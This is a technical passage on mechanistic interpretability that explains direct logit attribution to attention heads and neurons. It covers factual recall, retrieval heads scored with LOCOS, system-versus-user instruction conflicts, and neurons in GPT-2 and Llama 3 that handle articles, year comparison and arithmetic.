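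The word "additive" is easy to read too much into, because direct contributions add up to the logit by construction. The discovery is that many of these contributions depend on only the subject or only the relation. The relation could instead have directed a few heads to extract only the requested fact, and relation heads would then have contributed little.

The researchers compared the importance of the four mechanisms by adding up each one's contribution to the right answer's logit over the whole dataset. Subject heads supplied 18%, relation heads 24%, mixed heads 27% and MLP layers 30%. These shares leave out several components that lower that logit, so they don't describe all of it.

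They also removed each mechanism's direct contribution and measured the loss. On country prompts, removing the relation heads' contribution raised the loss from 0.51 to about 4.1, so the typical probability of the right country fell from about 60% to under 2%, even though these heads barely favor the right country over others. This makes sense because the probability of "Italy" depends on how its logit compares with those of all other words in the vocabulary, including "France" and "Spain".

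On sports prompts, removing the subject heads' contribution raised the loss by 17%, compared with 346% for the mixed heads. Mixed heads also attend to the athlete's name, so they probably carry much of the information about the athlete.

### A source position is not an input word

Chughtai and colleagues say that the boundaries between head types are somewhat arbitrary, especially for mixed heads. Their own figures for head 26.8, a mixed head, show why. On the Eiffel Tower prompt it adds 1.815 to "France" from the subject and 0.086 from the relation, a ratio of 21. On the Colosseum prompt the ratio for "Italy" is about 9. A cutoff of 10 falls between two examples of what looks like the same behavior. (Given the Taj Mahal, this head's top token is "Paris".)

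Moving the cutoff would relabel some heads but not change the overall pattern. A more serious problem is that the relation's token positions may already hold information about the subject. In Pythia-6.9b, a larger model, head 26.6 reads only from the relation's positions, so the ratio test classifies it as a relation head. Yet it raises the logit of "basketball" for Michael Jordan and "soccer" for David Beckham.

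The researchers suspected that an earlier head had copied facts about the athlete to the position of "sport". To test this, they blocked all attention from the relation's tokens to the subject's. Head 26.6 then raised the logits of the same sports for every athlete, so the contribution originally attributed to the relation had included information from the subject.

A similar test on Pythia-2.8b gave much weaker results. Blocking attention from the earlier relation tokens to the subject worsened the right answer's rank in the relation's contribution by 167 places on average. Nearly all of this came from one of the 18 cases, in which an answer that already ranked below 22,000th dropped another 2,860 places. The median change was two places. There were exceptions, such as head 21.23 on the Colosseum prompt, where the right answer dropped from first to 78th.

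The length of the subject may also matter. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) reports that, in every model tested, the token right after the subject has a larger causal effect on the answer when the subject is a single token. It suggests that a one-token subject has too few positions for facts to build up, so some of this happens at the next token. If so, much of the contribution from "has" in "France has the capital city of" may come from "France".

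Longer prompts make the problem worse, because they offer more positions where earlier heads can store information about the subject.

### Tracing contributions back to the words

The method that Ferrando and colleagues used to correct for mixing, in the example with "upon", is called ALTI-Logit. It starts from the split by source position. Let $u^l_j$ be the amount that layer $l$'s heads together add to a logit from position $j$, and let $m^{l-1}_{j,s}$ be the estimated share of input token $s$ in the residual stream at $j$ as it enters that layer. The contribution traced to token $s$ is

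$$C_s = \sum_l \sum_j u^l_j \, m^{l-1}_{j,s}$$

To get the shares, the method estimates what proportion of each position comes from each position in the previous layer. The proportions for each position sum to 1. Multiplying the tables of these proportions across successive layers gives each input token's share at any depth. Without mixing, each position would consist entirely of its own token, and the formula would reduce to the plain split.

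The main example is "A report about the Impressionists", which should continue with "has" to agree with "report", even though the plural "Impressionists" is closer to the verb. GPT-2 small gives "has" a probability of 2.2% and "have" 0.1%, a logit difference of 3.1. ALTI-Logit attributes this difference mainly to "report". Two gradient methods and a method that deletes one word at a time don't identify "report", and they disagree with each other.

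In similar tests, GPT-2 XL was considerably more likely to choose the wrong form when the words that determine the grammar made only a small traced contribution.

ALTI-Logit makes the strong assumption that a residual stream is a weighted average of the streams in the layer before, with one weight per position for everything the stream there contains. Heads copy selectively, so this can be badly wrong for a head like 26.6. Suppose (with invented numbers) that a head adds 1.4 to "basketball" and 1.0 to "tennis" from the position of "sport", and that the extra 0.4 is entirely due to "Michael Jordan". If the name makes up 10% of the residual stream there, ALTI-Logit attributes 0.14 for "basketball" and 0.10 for "tennis" to it. The difference due to the name is then 0.04 instead of 0.4.

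ALTI-Logit also traces only what attention writes. The total for each word leaves out the MLP layers' direct contributions, which made up 30% of the logit on the factual prompts above. Ferrando and colleagues recommend using their method alongside others as a debugging tool, not as a definitive explanation. Blocking the relevant attention is a better way to test a specific suspicion, such as that facts about an athlete have moved to "sport", but it requires another run of the model for each path.

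### Additive recall in later studies

Later studies applied the split to related questions. In *How Do LLMs Acquire New Knowledge?*, Ou, Yao and colleagues (2025) used similar head types to follow GPT-2 models as they learned facts about invented people. The middle and deeper layers first developed the ability to extract facts, and the lower layers later improved their representations of the people. *Promote, Suppress, Iterate* (2025) examines questions with several right answers, such as the cities in a country. The model must also avoid repeating itself on these questions, so the study separates what attention reads from the subject and what it reads from previous answers.

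The outputs of attention heads at the point of recall also contain information about the relation. In *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, Popovič and Färber (2026) trained linear classifiers to identify which of five relations connected two names in a sentence, using the heads' outputs just before the second name in three Llama models and one Qwen model. The classifiers were about 90% accurate with the full outputs and about 65% accurate with only the part from the last token of the first name, compared with 20% for guessing.

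Much of the information about the relation therefore comes from other positions, as expected if relation heads exist. But 65% is still far above chance. The model had already processed the whole sentence with the names blanked out, so the first name's position may have contained some information about the relation. These results show what information a classifier can extract, not necessarily what the model uses.

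Facts that change over time provide the most direct test of additive recall. "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for" should continue with "Real Madrid", but if the year is 2020, the answer is "Juventus". *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (Niwa, Kaneko and Inui, 2026) studied such prompts in four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. It found that information about the year reaches the answer by two main routes. The information moves to the subject's tokens in the early and middle layers, and directly to the last position from the middle layers onward.

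They confirmed the route through the subject by copying the residual stream at the subject's last token from a prompt with one year into the same prompt with another year. This raised the answer for the first year, lowered the answer for the second and barely changed the answers for other years. A head that attends only to "Ronaldo" therefore also receives information about the year, but the plain split would assign its whole contribution to the subject.

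Niwa and colleagues then let only the subject's tokens read the year, only the last position read it, both, or neither. In three models, the separate gains from the two routes added up to within 5% of the gain from both together. In the fourth, a DeepSeek model, the sum fell 7% short. Unlike direct contributions, these gains don't have to add up, because later layers could respond to each change. That they nearly did is good evidence that the two routes work largely in parallel. Together they supplied 69% to 90% of the year's full effect, depending on the model.

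Their results give less support to the idea that subject heads work in much the same way whatever the relation. They selected the 10% of heads whose attention to the subject changed most when the relation changed, compared with when the year changed. They then removed only what each of these heads wrote from the subject's last token. This changed the model's top prediction, which had been correct, in 52% to 67% of prompts. Removing the same part from random heads with contributions of similar size changed it in 8% to 12%.

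The relation thus has a large influence on which heads read the subject, whereas Chughtai and colleagues saw only a few minor cases of this. The discrepancy could come from the newer study's mostly larger models, its use of five worked examples in each prompt, or its removals, which also affected later layers. Both studies could be right about what a given head extracts when it attends to the subject, since the newer experiment concerns the attention weights.

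In this setting, the upper MLP layers not only raise a category but also distinguish between two answers of the same type. Niwa and colleagues took what the last position reads from one year and added it to a run with another year, which recovered 37% to 49% of the difference between the two answers. With the last position's MLP outputs held fixed, it recovered at most 1%. A split by source position would therefore find almost no direct contribution from the year along this route. The preference for the right answer appears instead in the direct contributions of the upper MLP layers.

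## Finding heads that retrieve without copying in long documents

When the fact a model needs is in the prompt, perhaps thousands of tokens back, attention has to retrieve it. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, called the heads that do this "retrieval heads". They used the needle-in-a-haystack test, hiding a sentence in a long unrelated text and asking the model about it. One such sentence recommended eating a sandwich in Dolores Park on a sunny day as the best thing to do in San Francisco.

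A head gets credit for a token in the hidden sentence if it attends to that token more than to any other in the prompt and the model then outputs the same token. The head's retrieval score is the share of the sentence's tokens it gets credit for, so a head credited with 9 tokens out of 10 scores 0.9. Only about 3% to 6% of heads scored above 0.1, and roughly half or more scored zero. When Wu and colleagues masked the 50 highest-scoring heads, about 5% of the total, every model they tested fell below 50% on the needle test. Masking random heads lowered performance much less. Without its retrieval heads, a model might still write fluently but give the wrong answer, such as recommending the Golden Gate Bridge instead of the sandwich.

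This score counts only literal repetition. *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (2025) points out that it can miss heads involved in paraphrasing a passage or reasoning about it. The paper's proposed alternative still measures attention, so neither score measures what a head writes.

The gap shows up on the NoLiMa test (Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues, 2025). A hidden sentence says, for example, that Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question asks which character has been to Dresden. The question and the sentence share almost no words, so the model has to know that the opera house is in Dresden. When Gema and colleagues computed the 2024 retrieval score on both tests, the best head scored 0.97 on the ordinary needle test and 0.03 on NoLiMa.

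They attribute the drop to the scoring rule, because the most-attended token is rarely the one the model outputs. But some of the drop could come from dividing the number of copied tokens by the length of the hidden sentence, as Wu and colleagues do. If Gema and colleagues did the same, a head that perfectly copied a one- or two-token name from a 12-token sentence would still score below 0.2.

### Scoring what a head writes from a passage

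Gema and colleagues' replacement, Logit-Contribution Scoring or LOCOS, is the split by source position with one subtraction added:

1. Run the model on questions that it answers correctly. Whenever it outputs a token of the answer, compute each head's direct contribution to that token's logit from every source position.
2. Add up the contributions from the relevant passage.
3. Add up the contributions from the rest of the prompt, scale the total down to the length of the passage, and subtract it.
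4. Average the result over all answer tokens in all prompts.

For a passage $P$ of $n$ tokens in a prompt of $N$ tokens, the score of head $h$ at one answer token is

$$\sum_{j \in P} c_{h,j} \;-\; \frac{n}{N-n} \sum_{j \notin P} c_{h,j}$$

where $c_{h,j}$ is the contribution from position $j$, here without the division by the final normalisation scale.

In the earlier example with "Yuki" and the Eiffel Tower, LOCOS credits only the head that contributes 1.3 despite an attention weight of just 0.08 on the landmark. That head's OV term must be 1.3 / 0.08, or about 16, while the other head's is about 0. The 2024 retrieval score is zero for both heads because neither "Eiffel" nor "Tower" is the answer.

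A longer illustration, also with made-up but typical numbers, carries the calculation through for a 12-token passage in a prompt of 3,000 tokens:

| Part of the prompt | Tokens | Total contribution | Scaled to 12 tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Passage | 12 | 4.7 | 4.70 |
| Everything else | 2,988 | 58.3 | 0.23 |

The head's score for this token is 4.47. Its total direct contribution is 63, of which the passage supplies only 7%. LOCOS measures how much more the passage contributes than an average stretch of text of the same length, not how much of the answer's logit comes from the passage. This comparison removes whatever the head would add to the logit for "Yuki" regardless of where it attended.

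LOCOS uses only the answer's unembedding direction, so even after the subtraction, an irrelevant head that raises the logits of every character's name whenever it reads the passage would still score well.

The phrase "without copying" also needs care, because a head that attends to "Yuki" and copies it gets full credit from LOCOS. NoLiMa prevents the model from finding the passage by matching words from the question, but the name is still in the passage. A head may also write "Yuki" while reading from the landmark's position. Nothing about the Eiffel Tower implies Yuki, so an earlier head has presumably moved the name there, which is another case where a source position holds more than its input word. This is possible only when the name comes before the landmark, because information in these models never flows from later positions to earlier ones. When a NoLiMa sentence puts the landmark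 first, the head has to read the name itself or something after it.

Averaging over answer tokens can hide a head that matters only occasionally. *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic* (2026) found that the set of active retrieval heads changes considerably from one output token to the next, and that ablating the heads active at a given step badly damages performance. The risk is smaller on NoLiMa, where answers are two to five tokens long.

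### Disabling the heads that score highest

Gema and colleagues tested the ranking on six models: Qwen3 with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters, Gemma 3 with 12 and 27 billion, and OLMo 3.1 with 32 billion. The prompts were 1,000 to 5,000 tokens long, which is short for a long-context test.

Unlike the usual ablation, theirs left each head's value and output matrices alone and replaced its query, at every position, with an average query. The head still writes something, but where it attends no longer depends on the current token's query. Because the query is replaced throughout the prompt, the damage includes the loss of both the head's direct contribution and everything later layers would have done with its normal output.

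Answers were scored with ROUGE-L, which compares the word sequence of an output with that of the reference answer. Disabling the top 50 LOCOS heads in Qwen3-8B, about 4% of its heads, lowered the score from 0.401 to 0.000. Disabling the same number of heads chosen by the best attention-based method lowered it only to 0.292. Disabling LOCOS heads brought the score close to zero in five of the six models.

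Because a model that had stopped working would also score zero, Gema and colleagues tested the damaged models on two-number arithmetic and on facts learned in training, such as which country a city is in. Accuracy stayed near the baseline, so these heads matter much more for using the prompt than for recall or calculation.

These heads also help with ordinary retrieval. Disabling them hurt performance on the ordinary needle test in five of six models, though less steeply than on indirect retrieval. We would expect this if many of them copy the name once the model has found the right passage.

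Another control tests whether looking at a head's output adds anything, by dropping the OV term and applying the same subtraction to attention weights alone. If a head wrote equally strongly towards the answer from every position, the two scores would differ only by a constant factor. Gema and colleagues say that literal copying heads meet this condition, but this looks like a mistake, because such a head writes "Yuki" only from positions that hold "Yuki". On Gemma-3-27B, looking at the output mostly didn't help. When many heads were disabled, those picked by the attention-only score did more damage, and LOCOS did better only for the first few heads.

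### Is the test circular?

LOCOS selects heads that raise the answer's logit, so disabling them should lower that logit. Some of the effect on NoLiMa, and some of the advantage over methods that don't use the answer, therefore follows from how the heads were selected.

Gema and colleagues also disabled the 50 heads at the bottom of the ranking, whose push towards the answer they describe as coming mainly from outside the passage. If any push towards the answer were enough to make a head matter, this should have hurt performance too, but performance stayed near the baseline in all six models.

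The reply is weaker than it looks, because a head can get a negative score in two ways. With invented numbers:

| Head | From the passage | From elsewhere, scaled | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Supports the answer from elsewhere | +0.2 | +1.0 | −0.8 |
| Suppresses the answer | −0.8 | 0 | −0.8 |

The second head resembles head 10.7 in GPT-2 small. Disabling it should, if anything, help the model, so a lack of harm is not evidence for or against circularity. The control works only to the extent that the bottom 50 heads are of the first kind, and the score alone doesn't distinguish the two kinds.

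Tests that were not used to choose the heads are better evidence. MuSiQue questions require combining facts from several paragraphs, and BABILong questions require tracking where an object is after a long series of movements. Disabling the top 50 LOCOS heads reduced Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 0.55 to 0.08 on MuSiQue and from 0.62 to 0.20 on BABILong. Disabling random heads changed accuracy by no more than 0.05 in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and test.

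Disabling LOCOS heads did the most damage in six of those 12 combinations. On MuSiQue, disabling the heads chosen by the 2024 retrieval score did more damage in both Gemma models and in OLMo. On BABILong, disabling the 2024 score's heads slightly raised accuracy in three models, whereas disabling LOCOS heads lowered it in all six. LOCOS heads therefore matter beyond NoLiMa, but the method's large lead over attention-based scores does not hold on every task.

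### Late layers and individual heads

In Qwen3-8B, which has 36 layers, the ten highest-scoring groups of heads (sets that share value vectors) are all in layers 29 to 34. Gema and colleagues warn against concluding that retrieval happens there, because late heads tend to make larger direct contributions anyway. The top heads by the 2024 score are spread across a wider range of layers.

They checked for this bias in Gemma-3-27B with the tuned lens, which learns a linear map for each layer that predicts the final output from the residual stream at that point. Applying the map to each head's output corrects for some of the later processing. Most high-scoring heads were still in layers 35 to 60, but heads 11.26 and 11.27 now also stood out. A linear map can't account for what a later MLP layer does with a head's output, so this method may still miss other early heads.

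For a more demanding comparison, they used causal patching. They ran the model once with the passage and once with it removed or scrambled, inserted one head's output from the first run into the second, and measured how far this restored the answer's lead over the strongest alternative. Patching takes roughly a hundred times as much computation as the direct measure, so they did it for only two models. Both methods favored late layers, which suggests that the pattern is not just a product of the direct measure.

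The top ten heads by patching and the top ten by LOCOS had only two in common in Qwen3-8B and three in Gemma-3-12B. That is far more than chance, since two random sets of ten from the 1,152 heads in Qwen3-8B would share about 0.1 on average, but it is too few to trust LOCOS about any single head. The ablations are evidence that the selected heads matter as a group, because retrieval collapses when fifty are disabled together. They don't establish that the head ranked third matters more than the head ranked sixtieth. Patching can also underrate a head, because changing one head alone may have little effect if others carry the same information.

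LOCOS also ranked some layer-0 heads in Gemma-3-12B highly, but patching did not. Gema and colleagues suggest that these heads are either an artefact of the direct measure or part of a group in which no single head is essential. In either case, a layer-0 head receives only token embeddings, so it can raise the logit for "Yuki" by attending to that word but can't use what the passage says about Yuki.

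Gemma 3's extra normalisation of each block's output may also explain part of the odd result on Gemma-3-27B. LOCOS projects a head's raw output, and the adjustments for Gemma 3 that Gema and colleagues list don't include this normalisation's scale. Leaving it out could inflate the layer-0 heads' scores.

The bias matters when engineers use retrieval scores to save memory. A model stores keys and values for every token, which takes up a lot of memory on long prompts, so engineers use the scores to decide which heads' keys and values to keep in full. Gema and colleagues advise combining several detectors for this, since LOCOS alone could lead someone to compress middle layers that the model needs.

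### Comparing two instructions in one prompt

The same sums can compare two conflicting passages. *Who is In Charge?* used them on prompts with conflicting instructions, such as a system instruction to write at least ten sentences and a user instruction to write fewer than five. For the first token of Llama-3.1-8B's reply, it summed each instruction's contributions over all heads and layers.

The system instruction's share was at least as large as the user's in 6.5% of prompts. In a second set of prompts, the user's message contained both instructions and included a claim that most professionals follow one of them. That instruction's share was at least as large as the other's in 71% of these prompts.

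These figures fit the model's behavior partly because they are measured on the token the model chose. If the reply begins in French, the request for French will naturally have contributed more to its first word. The measure is also flawed because each instruction's share is its contribution divided by the sum of the two, and that sum can be negative. If the system instruction contributes −3 and the user's +1, the shares are 1.5 and −0.5, so the system instruction gets the larger share even though its contribution to the chosen token was negative. This could matter because the two contributions had opposite signs in about a quarter of the system–user prompts.

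In July 2026, Zeng and colleagues chose the heads for the value edits described earlier by comparing the sums head by head, which avoids the division. By default, their method, V-Steer, multiplies the chosen heads' value vectors by 3.5 at the system instruction and by 0.25 at the user's conflicting instruction. It does this once, before the model starts its reply.

To test whether the heads selected by attribution were the right ones, they applied the same edit to other sets of heads in Llama-3.1-8B. Without any edit, the model obeyed the system instruction 6.8% of the time.

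| Heads edited | Obeyed the system instruction | Replies that broke down into repetition |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Heads that favor the user's instruction | 83.5% | 0.02% |
| All heads | 83.9% | 0.29% |
| A random half | 58.6% | 0.35% |
| Only the heads not selected | 5.4% | 0.38% |
| Heads selected by a gradient method | 83.8% | 0.02% |

Editing the heads that the attribution did not select achieved nothing (fourth row), so the attribution does separate heads that matter for this conflict from heads that don't. But selecting heads isn't necessary to get obedience, since editing every head works just as well (first two rows). Selection does reduce the number of broken replies, though these were rare anyway.

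The gradient method estimates a head's total effect, including its effect through later layers. It did no better than the direct measure, which suggests that the direct measure loses little here, although accuracy is a weak way to compare the two methods when editing all heads gives the same result. The edit is also coarser than the attribution, because heads that share value vectors can't be edited separately. If one head is flagged, V-Steer changes its whole group.

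The attribution may also explain why stressing a constraint in the system message has so little effect. Adding "You must always follow this constraint" left almost the same heads favoring the user's text, and obedience rose only from 6.6% to 10.8% on one set of prompts.

V-Steer requires knowing which parts of the prompt conflict. Zeng and colleagues tried to find these parts automatically by clustering heads according to where they attend, but this reached only 34.2% obedience on the prompts in the table. Treating the whole system message and the whole user message as the two passages reached 82.9%. This weakens the user's question along with the conflicting instruction, and it lowered the model's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, from 66.1% to 57.6%. Reducing the user's values by a quarter instead of three quarters limited the loss to 1.9 points and still gave 60.6% obedience.

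Even when the two messages agreed, the standard method lowered scores by 2 points on average, and by 7.5 and 8.6 points on two tests of resistance to malicious requests. Zeng and colleagues leave open whether the selected heads form a stable mechanism for ranking instructions.

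## Single neurons that raise or lower a particular token

Chughtai and colleagues' analysis of factual recall did not split MLP layers into individual neurons. GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons in each layer and Llama 3 8B has 14,336, too many for anyone to read every neuron's contribution. Splitting a layer by neuron becomes useful when a few neurons supply most of the layer's contribution, or when the neurons fall into a few recognizable kinds.

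### Neurons as lists of promoted tokens

In 2021, Mor Geva and three co-authors found that the output vectors of neurons in a transformer's upper layers can be read as predictions of the next token. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space* (2022), Geva, Caciularu and colleagues extended this reading to every layer. They projected each neuron's output vector onto the whole vocabulary and sorted the tokens by score.

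In one study, graduate students looked for patterns in the top 30 tokens for each of 120 neurons in GPT-2 small, ten from each layer, to test whether the sorted lists were meaningful. A pattern had to cover at least four tokens. One list included "drinks", "coffee", "tea", "soda" and "sushi", and another was full of words like "which", "whose" and "whom". The students fit 37% of the tokens into some pattern, compared with 16% for random vectors with similar statistics. In a second model, which had whole words as tokens, the figures were 55% and 23%.

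Most of the tokens in GPT-2's lists fitted no pattern that the students noticed. Geva and colleagues think the students missed some patterns, because the task is hard (a list took 8.5 minutes on average) and they saw the tokens without any context. The outputs of whole layers were much harder to interpret. With function words and punctuation excluded, 11.8% of their top tokens fitted a pattern, compared with 36.7% for single neurons.

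Geva and colleagues also asked whether MLP layers work mainly by raising good candidate tokens or by lowering bad ones. In a 24-layer GPT-2, they took the ten neurons with the largest outputs in a layer. When the layer moved the model's final answer into first place and it stayed there, these neurons added 1.3 to its logit on average. When the layer displaced the leading candidate, they added 0.1 to that candidate's logit. Leading candidates therefore seem to lose first place mostly because other tokens' logits rise above theirs. Individual neurons can still suppress a token strongly. Even in the first case, the neuron among the ten with the most negative effect on the answer's logit typically subtracted 4.9 from it.

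In a causal test, researchers picked ten neurons whose lists contained words such as "safe" and "thank" and fixed their activations at 3. On prompts that tend to provoke toxic text, the share of toxic completions fell from 58.5% to 30.8%, but the model's general predictions became somewhat worse. The lists roughly predict what a neuron does when it is forced on, though part of this effect may pass through later layers.

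### Ranking a layer's neurons

A token list doesn't show whether a neuron is active on a given prompt. To find the neurons behind a particular prediction, one can proceed as follows:

1. Choose a token or a pair of candidates, and find the MLP layer with the largest direct contribution.
2. Multiply each neuron's activation by the projection of its output vector, and sort the neurons by the size of the product.
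3. Add up the products from the top of the list to see how many neurons make up most of the layer's total.
4. Replace those neurons' activations with zero or an average, rerun the model, and compare the damage with that from removing as many random neurons.

Step 3 can mislead because some neurons' contributions are positive and others are negative. If some of a layer's neurons add a total of 6 to a logit and the rest subtract 4, the layer's net contribution is 2, and a few of the positive neurons may add more than that by themselves. A statement that ten neurons supply 90% of a layer's contribution therefore means little without the negative contributions.

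In gated models, where activations can be strongly negative, step 2 also catches neurons that raise the tokens at the bottom of their lists.

Researchers have varied the ranking in step 2 a good deal, and some replaced it with patching.

### The neuron that predicts " an"

English uses "an" before a vowel sound, so a model that writes one token at a time has to choose the article before it writes the noun. In *We found an neuron in GPT-2*, Miller and Neo (2023) looked for the part of the model that determines this choice.

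"We Found An Neuron in GPT-2" abandoned GPT-2 small after failing to find a prompt for which " an" (with a leading space) was the top prediction. GPT-2 large gave " an" a probability of 64% on a prompt that mentions picking a pear and then ends with "I climbed up the apple tree and picked".

The logit lens showed the lead of " an" over " a" jumping after the MLP in layer 31 (of 36, counting from zero). Changing "apple" to "lemon" in the prompt made the model prefer " a". When the original outputs were then restored one layer at a time, restoring the MLP in layer 31 recovered 49% of the original logit difference. Restoring neuron 892 alone in that layer recovered 50%, so also restoring the layer's thousands of other neurons gave no further recovery on this prompt.

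This is because the neuron's output vector has a far higher dot product with " an" than with almost any other token, and the few other outliers are variants such as "An". No other neuron in the model has as high a dot product with " an". The dot product also shows that the neuron raises the logit of " an". The logit difference alone couldn't show this, since a neuron that lowered " a" would have produced the same difference.

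Miller and Neo ran the model on about 10 million tokens to see how the neuron behaves on other text. The higher the neuron's activation, the more often " an" was the model's top prediction, and at the highest activations it always was. The neuron fires on the token before " an". Neel Nanda stressed this in a comment on Miller and Neo's hackathon entry, because their summary sounded as if the neuron responded to " an" itself.

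The neuron's activation is a good guide to what the model predicts, which often differs from what the text contains. The token " an" occurred about 12,000 times in the sample, but it was the model's top prediction only 1,500 times.

The causal evidence comes from one pair of prompts, as Miller and Neo acknowledge. The 50% includes indirect effects, because restoring the neuron changes the input to the last four layers. Those layers may also explain why the two methods disagree. The logit lens suggests that layer 31 accounts for nearly all of the effect, whereas patching suggests that it accounts for half. Miller and Neo guess that on the "lemon" prompt the MLP in layer 33 adds a lot to " a", and that restoring layer 31 hardly changes this.

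They then looked for similar neurons by dot product alone, without patching. They first found a neuron for " though", but its activation predicted that word poorly because the neuron also promotes " however". They got better results by requiring the neuron and token to be each other's best match. For the five most exclusive pairs, activation and prediction were strongly related.

A reader of the post objected that the length of a neuron's output vector is partly arbitrary. In a model with ReLU activations, one could double the output vector and halve the input weights and bias without changing the model's output. The dot product would double, but the activation times the dot product would stay the same. This rescaling isn't exact for GPT-2, which uses GELU, but the objection is still a good reason to rank neurons by activation times dot product when activations are available.

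None of this explains how the model predicts that a vowel is coming. When Miller and Neo compared the residual stream with neuron 892's input weights, the match increased gradually from layer 16, and no single layer stood out.

Two later studies of other models suggest an answer. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) gave Qwen3 models prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is", which should continue with "an accountant". They replaced the MLP layers' neurons with features from transcoders, which are separately trained networks that imitate an MLP layer using many more units, only a few of which are active at once. Features for "accountant" were active before the model had written the article, and setting such features to zero made "an" less likely. The effect was much weaker when Hanna and Ameisen kept all other features fixed, so that only the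 direct contribution changed. The planned noun's features therefore affect the article largely through other features that promote it, and a direct attribution would credit those other features.

*How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?* (Kim and Lee, 2026) found a single direction in three small models' token embeddings that separates words starting with a vowel sound from the rest, even exceptions such as "hour" and "university". Kim and Lee translated this direction to the position where the model chooses the article and changed the residual stream along it, which flipped 84% to 90% of the choices at the best layer. Neither study examined GPT-2 large, so they don't show whether neuron 892 receives a signal of this kind.

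### Greater-than needs many neurons

Predicting a year is harder for neurons than predicting an article, because the right answers change with the prompt. *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (Hanna, Liu and Variengien, 2023) tested GPT-2 small on sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where the next token should be a number above 32. Across 10,000 sentences, the total probability of valid end years exceeded that of invalid ones by 81.7 percentage points.

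Path patching was used to replace components' outputs with those from sentences whose start year ended in 01. The MLPs in layers 8 to 11 mattered most, and several attention heads supplied them with the start year. The layer 10 MLP suits direct attribution best, because replacing its direct contribution to the logits lowered performance by 56%, while replacing only what it passes to layer 11 lowered it by 16%.

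They then replaced the direct contribution of each of layer 10's 3,072 neurons in turn. Most made almost no difference. For those that did, they drew up a table of contributions, with a row for each start year $Y$ and a column for each end year $Z$. Leaving out normalisation, the entry for neuron $n$ is

$$c_n(Y, Z) = g_n(Y)\,(w_n \cdot u_Z)$$

where $g_n(Y)$ is the neuron's activation, $w_n$ its output vector and $u_Z$ the unembedding direction of the end year. Every row is the same list of projections multiplied by a different number. But the correct pattern changes its shape from row to row, since "40" is a valid end after 1720 and an invalid one after 1750. A single neuron can't raise "40" in one case and lower it in the other unless its activation changes sign, and GPT-2's activations barely go below zero.

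Several neurons together can do it, as in this invented example with three end years:

| Neuron | Activation after 1720 | Activation after 1750 | Projection on "10" | Projection on "40" | Projection on "70" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 2.0 | 2.0 | −1 | 0 | +1 |
| B | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | +1 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 1.5 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

After 1720, the three neurons add −2 to "10", 1.5 to "40" and 2 to "70". After 1750, they add −2, −1.5 and 2 to the same tokens. Neuron A always raises later years relative to earlier ones, and B and C determine whether "40" is raised or lowered.

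The real neurons are less regular. One of the ten most important raises the logits of later end years regardless of the start year. Another is inactive for start years between about 10 and 50. A third lowers the logits of all end years when the start year is in roughly the last decade of the century, which does little to favor one year over another but makes other tokens relatively more likely.

Hanna and colleagues found that the ten most important neurons add up to a rough greater-than pattern, and the top 100 or 200 to a sharper one, with a clear rise just after the start year. A single layer would need nearly a hundred neurons to produce a perfect step for all 97 start years, because each neuron's table has rank one and the perfect step has rank about 97. An approximation is enough for the model, though it still takes many neurons.

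Their tables ignore the final normalisation, so they repeated the analysis with path patching, which includes it. The patterns were the same apart from their scale. Patching the top ten neurons together also gave the same result as adding their separate effects.

The neurons also respond when a larger number doesn't make sense. When a prompt gives the year a war ended and GPT-2 small has to predict the year it started, the model still predicts a later year, using the same components.

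In *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, the interpretability company Goodfire repeated the analysis with learned features in place of neurons. The features came from a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature can write to its own layer and all later ones. Goodfire chose influential features on a prompt with the start year 1711, then computed their contributions for about 100 start years.

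The top feature for the answer "18" lowers end years up to about 12 and raises later ones, especially those above 60. Goodfire was puzzled that it depends so little on the start year, raising "62" even after 1790. This is partly because these features can't have negative activations, so a feature that raises "62" after one start year can't lower it after another. But the feature could have been inactive after 1790, and it differs from some of the neurons in that it wasn't.

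Other features are much narrower. One is active only for start years from 6 to 14 and another only for 11, which looks more like a lookup table than a comparison. A third raises even end years after odd start years, and on ordinary text it fires before the second half of a contrast, such as "cons" in "pros and cons". A fourth raises multiples of 5.

Some of the features respond only to years near 11, which isn't surprising because Goodfire selected the features on a prompt about 1711. The replication relies on contribution tables and example texts, without ablations, so it is weaker evidence than neuron patching about what GPT-2 small uses.

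### Arithmetic by overlapping rules

Larger models can do arithmetic such as "226 – 68 =". In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) looked for the neurons responsible in Llama 3 8B. This model has a separate token for every number up to 1,000, so it gives these answers in one step. A few attention heads copy the two numbers and the operator to the last position. A simple classifier could read the answer at that position only from layer 16 onwards, so the researchers concentrated on the MLPs in the second half of the model.

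Neurons were ranked by replacing each one's activation with its value from a different arithmetic prompt, which measures the neuron's total effect and not only its direct effect. Keeping about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, was enough to preserve most of the model's preference for the right answer when the other neurons' activations were replaced with averages. These averages came from arithmetic prompts, so they could still carry the information that a number comes next, and the 200 neurons in each layer account for which number it is.

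For each important neuron, Nikankin and colleagues compared the sums that activate it with the numbers it promotes:

| Layer and neuron | Operation | Most active when | Among the numbers it promotes most |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 31, 9208 | Addition | The result is between 240 and 270 | 254, 255, 253 |
| 31, 2919 | Addition | The result has 6 as its tens digit | 164, 163, 464 |
| 29, 1647 | Subtraction | The result is divisible by 8 | 192, 384, 288 |
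| 30, 8806 | Subtraction | The two numbers are equal | 0, 000, 006 |
| 16, 10226 | Addition | Either number is below 100 | 922, 169, 322 |

The first four neurons raise plausible answers directly. The last one promotes numbers that have no obvious connection to what activates it. Nikankin and colleagues think that neurons like this, which respond to only one of the two numbers, often encode information for later layers. If so, projecting their output vectors onto number tokens would be uninformative, and direct attribution would miss most of their effect.

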